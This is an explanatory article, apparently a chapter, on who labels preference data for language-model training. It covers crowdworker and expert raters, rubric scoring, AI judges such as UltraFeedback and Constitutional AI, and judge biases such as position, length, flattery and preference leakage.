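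The researchers used more checks than Anthropic had. They admitted only people with a Prolific approval rating above 95%, included two attention checks, excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes, and looked for people who gave everything the same rating. Together these checks removed about a quarter of the recruits. The remaining participants took a median of about ten minutes, or at most 24 seconds per rating even if they skipped the consent form and the definitions. The researchers spent about $6,000 on pay.

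#### Differences between the ratings

People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. Some of this disagreement was related to gender, politics and race. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, that conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

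These percentages refer to odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 30% of women agreed that a response was toxic, odds 18% lower would mean that about 26% of men did. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so a rater's group is a poor predictor of how that person will rate a given response. Raters in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

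#### Differences between the models

The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

| Ratings used for training | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
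| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the raters' group did affect the models, but the effect was narrow. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than models trained on men's, and which group rated emotional awareness had no significant effect on the models' toxicity.

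Differences in strictness between the groups may explain this result more simply than the idea that liberals taught the models more empathy. Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, and training on generous ratings would change a model less than training on harsh ones. The choice of judge also matters, because GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness may happen to be closer to those of liberal and White participants, which would raise the scores of models trained on their feedback. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini with two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't show whether Black or conservative readers would have scored the models the same way.

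#### The effect of scales and disagreement

The researchers also varied how they processed the ratings but kept the same raters. This table shows how much each version of the toxicity ratings lowered the models' toxicity compared with no training.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
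| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Using a five-point scale instead of a two-point one made a difference of 0.044, only slightly larger than the gender gap. The training algorithm also had a big effect. In joint training on toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered it by 0.020.

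Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information and that discarding it makes models less safe. The figures only partly support this, because the treatments also gave the models different amounts of data. The full set had about 5,500 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of responses, so the unanimous set would have held around 260. The two-point version also dropped every neutral rating.

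Majority voting also probably produced many ties, since each response had about three raters and five possible ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why it did hardly better than picking one rater. Averaging also leaves a single label per response, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the benefit came from using all the raters' judgements, which reduces noise, and not necessarily from preserving minority views.

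The study's main weakness is its narrow material, since disagreement over rude replies to questions about women may not resemble disagreement over immigration or medical advice. Conservatives also made up only 19% of the sample. All seven models started with little or no safety training, so there was plenty of toxicity to remove. A commercial model whose replies are already polite might show smaller differences between groups, or none.

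#### Raters' countries in PRISM

A smaller experiment looked for a less direct influence. Researchers took PRISM ratings by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations in which participants could talk about anything and leaving out those about values or controversies. For each country, they trained a copy of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on about 600 pairs. They then used questions from international opinion surveys to test whether each model had moved towards the views of its raters' country.

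None of the four models had reliably adopted the opinions of the country whose ratings it was trained on. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, including the models trained on Chilean and Mexican ratings, so their views probably came from the original Qwen model. The models differed slightly in style. The American-trained model used more colons, for instance, and the British-trained one used more question marks. But a classifier trying to tell those two apart was right only 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

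This result is compatible with Ali's, because Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings of toxicity and then measured toxicity, while the PRISM experiment tested whether preferences about everyday conversation would spread to political opinions. It was also a weak test. The model was tiny, the datasets were small, and PRISM's responses seldom differ in the stance they take, so the labels could seldom record a preference for one stance over another. The result gives some reason to doubt that models absorb raters' whole outlook from their ratings of neutral material, but it gives no reason to think that raters' opinions are harmless when the responses do take sides.

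### "Delve"

The best-known claim about raters' influence concerns the word "delve", whose use in scientific abstracts rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. In 2024 *The Guardian* suggested that this happened because AI companies outsource labelling to English-speaking African countries, and "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

The published facts offer little evidence that OpenAI's early contractors were Nigerian or Kenyan. Of the 19 who answered the InstructGPT survey, none gave either nationality, and one was Zimbabwean. But 19 people are too few to settle the question, and OpenAI later employed other workers.

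In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words that language models overuse and that had become much more common in scientific abstracts. They found no evidence that the models' architecture or original training text caused the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with human feedback contributing to it, but participants in an exploratory online study seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words.

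Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), gives stronger evidence about overused words in general. They compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after training on human feedback to find the words the later version favoured. They then imitated the labelling process by asking people to choose between variants of a text. Participants systematically preferred the variants containing such words.

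So raters can reward particular words, and training could amplify even a slight preference for them. This doesn't show that the words come from the raters' own dialect, because a hurried rater in any country might take "intricate" as a sign of a sophisticated answer. The comparison between Llama versions also can't separate the effect of preference labels from that of the example answers used in SFT, which could have introduced the same vocabulary.

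### Workers who use AI

Developers who pay crowdworkers for human judgement may sometimes get a language model's output instead. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 MTurk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using a classifier and records of the workers' keystrokes, they estimated that between 33% and 46% of the summaries involved a language model. In a later experiment the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder.

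These were writing tasks, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort. Choosing between two responses takes one click, so pasting both into a chatbot first would usually be slower. Workers have more reason to use a chatbot when they must justify their choice in writing, as many of Community Alignment's annotators did, or write an example answer, as OpenAI's contractors did. HH-RLHF and InstructGPT predate ChatGPT, so their workers had few such tools.

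Attention checks do little to catch workers who consult a chatbot, because the chatbot can follow an instruction to select "Neutral". If several workers consult the same chatbot, their answers will become more alike. The higher agreement rate could look like an improvement, and a developer who rewards agreement will pay them for these matching answers.

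## Experts as raters

Developers hire experts to catch mistakes that crowdworkers miss, but they use the word "expert" for three groups. Domain specialists have a qualification or work experience in the subject, such as a physician who rates medical advice. In-house annotators have repeated training in a developer's labelling rules, but may know no more about the subject than a crowdworker. A developer's own researchers also label data, usually small amounts that they use to check everyone else's labels, as Anthropic's researchers did for HH-RLHF.

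In-house annotators and researchers usually label data as part of a regular job. Most specialists are freelancers, and developers find them through suppliers such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI.

### What specialist suppliers sell

Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* shows how one supplier selects people. Applicants send a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for about three minutes and complete a short paid test. They must be at or just past master's level, or have a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two to three years' experience. The pay is $50 to $60 an hour.

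More specialized experts can earn much more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. Rates for similar work vary widely. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed law, medicine and finance roles at $300 an hour from Surge AI and $24 from a smaller supplier. Some platforms known for crowdwork now recruit specialists, and PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific.

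Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human preference data costs about $500,000. The data arrives in batches, and buyers throw out much of the first ones while they and the supplier are still settling the method. The contract often forbids the buyer to release the data, and outsiders normally do not see the instructions given to the experts, so they cannot tell which preferences were the experts' own.

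Suppliers also sell rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The journalist Josh Dzieza described this trade in an article for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what good work requires. Mercor, one of the suppliers, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

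One of them, a content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped after two days. Her next job was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, and she worked until she had to sleep. Almost Social (2026) quotes a passage in which another worker asked how long the tasks would last: "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." Specialists may work in a hurry even if they know more than crowdworkers.

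### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric gives each criterion a number of points, negative for faults. *LexRubric* and similar projects add up the points for the criteria that a response meets:

S(response) = Σ pⱼ · [1 if the response meets criterion j, otherwise 0]

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtracts 8 for suggesting a dangerous dose of a drug. A response that meets the first two criteria gets 14 points, and one that advises emergency care but suggests the dangerous dose gets 2. A language model can check the criteria, so the experts do not have to read every response. A developer can use the scores to label one response as better or directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Rubricon* (2026) uses physicians' rubrics in training experiments and cites earlier work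 that used automatically generated rubrics as rewards.

Rubrics let experts record preferences that comparisons can't capture. For example, a physician can write a criterion about emergency care even if no response mentions it. However, that criterion will not affect training until the model produces a response that meets it.

The best-known set of expert rubrics is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. The paper names cost as the main limit on such work. For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal tasks, three experts worked on each question in turn. Each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 for a reference answer and rubric, so paying all three cost about $130 to $220 per question.

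Rubric makers also pay experts to check each other. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, independent experts marked every criterion as valid or not and agreed with the authors 93.9% of the time. Approving a colleague's criterion is easier than thinking of it independently, so this is weak evidence that two experts would write similar rubrics.

*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) also uses AI models to check clinicians' verdicts. If at least two of three models disagree with a clinician about whether a response meets a criterion, the clinician reconsiders and makes the final decision. This can catch mistakes, but every change moves the labels towards the models' view, because each verdict is either true or false and clinicians revisit only those that most of the models dispute.

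### HelpSteer3

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses specialists for ordinary comparisons. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged its 40,476 pairs. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding questions, and a company called Translated supplied those for other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, code raters needed software engineering experience, and multilingual raters needed to be fluent. General questions, which had no such requirement, make up 46% of the pairs.

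Three to five people judged each pair. They could search the web but not use AI tools. NVIDIA then kept the three ratings closest to each other, and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. It considered the discarded pairs too subjective or thought their raters had missed something. The remaining ratings agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is poor evidence of how often specialists agree, because NVIDIA removed the largest disagreements before calculating it. Filtering this way may also remove some of the questions on which people's values differ most.

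The supplier may also affect the labels. Scale AI's raters mostly judged one response "better", while Translated's raters hedged more. NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly. Another possible explanation is that the multilingual prompts were easier.

Reward models trained on this dataset beat the best earlier results on two benchmarks by about 10 percentage points. NVIDIA did not train a matching model on crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs, so the gain could also come from the harder prompts, the larger dataset or the underlying model.

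### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

The public dataset MultiPref can be used to compare experts with crowdworkers directly. It came from a study of how to route items between human and AI raters, and it contains 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items. To avoid breaking ties between raters, Jha focused on the 2,885 items (27.6%) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%. The crowdworkers were hardly more consistent than the experts, since the figures imply that they agreed with each other on only about 55% of the items where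 the experts agreed.

Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because items on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easier. The figure does not isolate the effect of expertise, because two pairs of experts would also sometimes contradict each other, and MultiPref has too few experts per item to estimate how often. The dataset also has no answer key, so the comparison cannot establish which group was right.

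#### Why the ranking stayed the same

Despite these disagreements, experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if their changes differ by more than the gap between them. This difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while the gaps in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 2.5 and 0.8 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping but did not.

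Adding models to the same range makes the gaps smaller. Jha calculated how likely at least one swap would be if the models were evenly spaced:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha also got 28% for the real six-model ranking by resampling the data, and cites the match as support for the other rows. But the real ranking was not evenly spaced, and its closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of its order changing must have been at least 38%. The exact probabilities are therefore doubtful. The conclusion that a long ranking would probably change is safer, because it depends mainly on the gaps shrinking.

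Jha warns that a stable ranking should not reassure anyone training a reward model, because reward models learn from individual labels. This is plausible, but Jha did not train a reward model to test it. As with crowdworkers' errors, the disagreements would matter most if they followed a consistent pattern.

#### Which group AI judges resemble

Jha also had three open AI models judge a sample of the pairs, with the two responses shown in both orders. On pairs where a model gave the same verdict both times, all three models agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Across all pairs the differences were smaller, and for two of the models they were no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order changed, so the order of the responses mattered more than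 the choice of human group.

One possible explanation is that the AI models learned crowdworkers' tastes from their own preference training. Jha suggests this but could not test it without a record of the models' training data.

In an older comparison, by contrast, trained annotators and members of the public mostly agreed. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training and people hired from the general public judge 209 pairs of responses from a model made by the Chinese company Baichuan. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, about nine pairs. On the rest, only one group called a tie.

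The researchers then had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the human groups had disagreed on them. It matched the in-house annotators on 64% and the public on 44%. Because most of these pairs were disputed, the 64% isn't comparable with the 70% agreement between the human groups, though Yan and colleagues set the two figures side by side as if they showed that AI labels were less reliable. The result may differ from Jha's because these annotators were experts in the labelling rules rather than in a subject, because the questions included maths and logic, or because GPT-4 is a different judge from the one Jha used.

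### Three psychiatrists

Experts can also disagree because they have different ideas of what a good answer should do. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. Four language models wrote 90 answers each. The psychiatrists practised using the scales together for 90 minutes, then independently rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist.

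The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or from error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor reliability. Raters disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD.

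Reliability was lowest for ratings of how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of answers a 2 on this quality, including 96% of the answers that Expert A gave a 4. Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, because the model could not know how isolated a user was or what help they had. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested seeing a professional and did not claim to be therapy.

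The interviews suggested a broader philosophy behind each expert's ratings. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed the user's culture and stage of life. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings is a policy choice. If Expert A gives an answer a 4 and Expert C gives it a 2, the average of 3 matches neither view.

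These reliability figures probably exaggerate the problem for preference datasets. If Expert C marks every answer two points lower than Expert A, reliability falls, but both experts still rank the answers in the same order. The experts' philosophies could also change the order. Expert B might prefer a warm answer with no disclaimer to a cold one with a disclaimer, and Expert C the reverse. The psychiatrists did not compare answers directly, so the study cannot show how often this would happen.

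The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so the researchers also could not separate the effect of a philosophy from that of a personal habit. They could not check how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody rated the same answer twice. The paper describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear whether Expert C considered the answers more harmful than the other experts did, or less.

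#### A larger study of physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether responses met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but which physician was judging explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Hardly any were much stricter or more lenient than their colleagues. The criterion explained 15.8%, and most of the remaining variation depended on the particular case.

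The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast. HealthBench's physicians answered yes or no to a specific criterion, while the psychiatrists used five-point scales for qualities as broad as empathy. The 2.4% also reflects only differences in overall strictness, so a physician who is strict about disclaimers and relaxed about everything else would barely affect it. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to differ in how they applied each criterion, those differences accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criteria. Differences in philosophy like those among the three psychiatrists could explain some of that variation.

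Missing information was a clearer cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Expert B described the same difficulty in the psychiatric study, where raters had to imagine the person receiving the answer and might each imagine someone different. Adding details to the prompts could therefore remove some disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

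### The case for and against experts

The main argument for using experts is that other raters can't see some faults. Telling someone "you're doing fine" may feel supportive but, as Expert A pointed out, it could delay treatment for years. The user might well give that answer a thumbs-up, and a crowdworker could easily prefer it for its warmth. A rater has to know how such cases develop to recognise the harm. The earlier findings that crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers also suggest that experts should help where answers can be wrong, but neither Jha nor Yan's team tested this against known errors.

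Experts can also recognise answers better than the ones they would write themselves. HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, has 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidates. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed, and at least three checked each task. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the model scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. So by the profession's own criteria, doctors' example answers would have been worse training material than the model's. But OpenAI made both the test and the product, and doctors may write answers too brief to score well on a rubric.

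The objection to using experts is that they bring professional norms that users may not share. NVIDIA asked its software engineers to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. Comments and consistent style matter to a team maintaining a program for years, but less to someone who needs a script once. In medicine, the norms include disclaimers and referrals. Jafari and colleagues point out that when a chatbot ends a supportive conversation by referring the user elsewhere, people with little access to professionals could lose the most, but that not doing so could be worst for someone in acute danger.

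Experts are also unrepresentative of the general population. In HelpSteer3, 86% of the raters of science answers were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The coding group was more varied, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. All three psychiatrists had trained in the United States. A rater's background matters little in judging whether a dose is dangerous, because the answer is the same everywhere, but it matters more in judging how directly to advise someone about a family conflict, where a medical degree gives the rater no special authority.

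Patients, carers and community health workers also know things about mental health care that psychiatrists may not. Jafari and colleagues argue that using only clinicians decides who gets to define the correct answer without settling the disagreement about values. Adding these groups would probably increase disagreement, and the researchers do not want developers to remove it by averaging the ratings. They propose that experts state their philosophy before rating, and that developers store it with each label. A crisis line could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. The researchers acknowledge that this works less well for a general chatbot, which cannot know whether its next user is in crisis or just curious about coping with stress.

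## Labels made by AI models

A developer who uses a language model to label preference data has to tell the model what to look for. The instructions may be a single request to pick the better answer or a long published document. When the instructions don't settle which answer is better, the labelling model, usually called the "judge", chooses based on preferences it acquired in its own training. AI labels therefore reflect both the views of the people who wrote the instructions and the preferences of the judge.

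### UltraFeedback: scoring four aspects

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and many smaller open models. Cui, Yuan and colleagues deliberately included strong and weak models from the same series. Models in a series tend to write in a similar style, so that style would appear in both good and bad answers, and a reward model could not simply learn to treat it as a sign of quality.

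GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to give a reason for each score. The prompt for each aspect explained what the scores meant and showed all four answers together, so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. In a separate request, GPT-4 criticised each answer and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10, the scale in the first section's "OK" example.

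One user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 gave these scores for instruction-following:

| Model | Its answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Two sentences recommending the morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Two short paragraphs recommending a meal with healthy fats, perhaps in the morning | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | A greeting, four numbered tips and two reminders to consult a professional | 5 |
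| UltraLM-13B | Three paragraphs on sunlight, meals, doses and medication | 5 |

GPT-4 marked down its own answer for not giving more detail about the factors involved, although the user had asked only for the consensus.

To turn the scores into labels, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's scores on the four aspects and treated the answer with the higher average as the preferred one. Four answers make six possible pairs, so the prompts could have produced 383,802 pairs. The dataset has 340,025, and most of the missing pairs were probably ties. Averaging also gives each aspect equal weight, so an answer that scores 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else gets the same average as an answer that scores 4 throughout.

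Most preference training ignores how far apart two answers are, but Cui and colleagues kept this information in their reward model's loss:

−log σ(R(p, r⁺) − R(p, r⁻) − m)

Here m is the difference between the two answers' scores, rescaled to at most 1. The larger m is, the further apart the reward model has to place the two answers.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with people by asking three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. But on maths, coding and logic, GPT-4 judged fewer pairs to be ties than the students did, and more to be losses for the researchers' own model. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' verdicts. GPT-4 could therefore replace a typical student in judging matters of taste, but it was less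 reliable on questions with checkable answers.

### Constitutional AI: comparing answers against a principle

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to replace crowdworkers' judgements of harm with a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They began with supervised fine-tuning. A model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer in light of a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 provocative prompts, and a judge model compared them.

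The judge received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle, and the two responses marked (A) and (B), followed by "The answer is:". The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

The judge did not have to write anything. The researchers read off the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one:

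label for A = Pr(A) / (Pr(A) + Pr(B))

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label records a 75% preference for A. These "soft" labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner.

The researchers also tried letting the judge reason in writing first. The judge usually named a winner in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore kept these labels between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only 0.41, however certain the judge was.

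The AI labels covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons, and they trained one reward model on both sets. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained entirely on human labels. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The workers who labelled the older data had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a change in what Anthropic wanted, made after the older labels were collected.

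### Who writes the principles

Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles ad hoc, and recommended that a larger group develop future ones. But company staff still write the main documents. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, in which it explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways instead of just listing principles. Outside experts and earlier Claude models commented on drafts. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

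OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. In a related method called deliberative alignment, OpenAI gives a judge model the relevant safety rules and has it score answers against them.

Both companies have also asked the public for input. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the results. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge model responses, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed parts of it. The companies still chose the questions and decided how to turn the replies into written rules. The public had no control over how a judge would apply those rules to a particular pair of responses.

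### Early comparisons with human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compares AI and human labels for the same prompts and responses, which isolates the effect of the rater. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Google's PaLM 2 Large supplied the AI labels, and the researchers trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model on each set of labels. Human evaluators then assessed the results.

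| Measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, which accounted for part of the improvement. After the researchers adjusted for length, the win rates fell to 59% and 61%.

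With its best prompt, PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, while human raters in the original dataset had agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. This comparison favors the AI because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (68% versus 76% on helpfulness). Yet people liked the chatbots trained with each kind of reward model about equally. The study did not measure values, and equally popular models may still differ in their habits or values.

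Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) similarly puts an AI judgement at about $0.05 and three minutes of human work at $0.75. At those prices, one judgement for each pair in UltraFeedback would cost about $17,000 from an AI and $255,000 from people. AI labels also spare workers from reading thousands of abusive replies, and a developer who changes its mind can rewrite the instructions and relabel everything.

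A judge also applies the same instructions to every pair without getting tired, but its mistakes are consistent too. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this as a fixed bias added to the true reward:

R_AI = R* + δ

An AI judge's score for a response can be written as R* + δ, where R* is the reward that the developer wants and δ is the judge's bias, which might be toward long or confident answers. When the judge compares two responses, its error is the difference between their values of δ. Unlike the errors in careless human choices, this error does not cancel out, so a model trained on a larger dataset only learns the bias more precisely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a judge's bias can distort the goal of training even though AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries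 and dialogue.

### Biases of AI judges

#### Order of presentation

Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models the same pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary and the smallest nearly always chose the second. Jha still found this problem in open models in 2026.

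A developer can correct for a judge's bias toward the first response by asking twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. If the judge gives 70% to whichever response comes first, each response gets 70% once and 30% once, so both average 50% and the label becomes a tie. This doubles the number of queries. If the developer asks only once, randomising the order still turns the bias into noise that favours no particular kind of answer.

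#### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Judges may prefer long answers because long answers are often better. To separate length from quality, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

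The researchers compared the human majority's choices with those of four open reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations, a poor result given that guessing would produce a conflict about half the time. However, the pairs differed mainly in one superficial feature, which gave the models less to base a choice on than ordinary pairs would.

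How often the models' choices conflicted with people's varied by feature. Models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so reward models conflicted with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' conflict rate was above 50%. Reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, whereas the AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

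Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in Skywork, the preference collection on which all four reward models were trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Jargon in ordinary pairs may accompany real expertise, so a reward model can learn to favor jargon and keep favoring it when the expertise is missing. The researchers added training pairs in which the artificially altered answer lost, but this reduced the conflict rate only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

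#### The judge's own writing

A judge may also favour text it wrote itself. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found this. It also compares model rankings on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, with those on Arena, where people vote. GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval, but one model moving one place is little evidence. In the vitamin D example, GPT-4 scored its own answer below those of two weaker models.

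Their main experiment examined a less obvious problem they call preference leakage, in which a judge may favour a model that learned from the judge's own answers or those of a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the students.

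The leakage score measures how much a student gains when the judge is the model whose answers it was trained on. Suppose a student trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students being compared. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The students based on Qwen showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini, so its style or its judgements may account for much of the effect.

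Leakage also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
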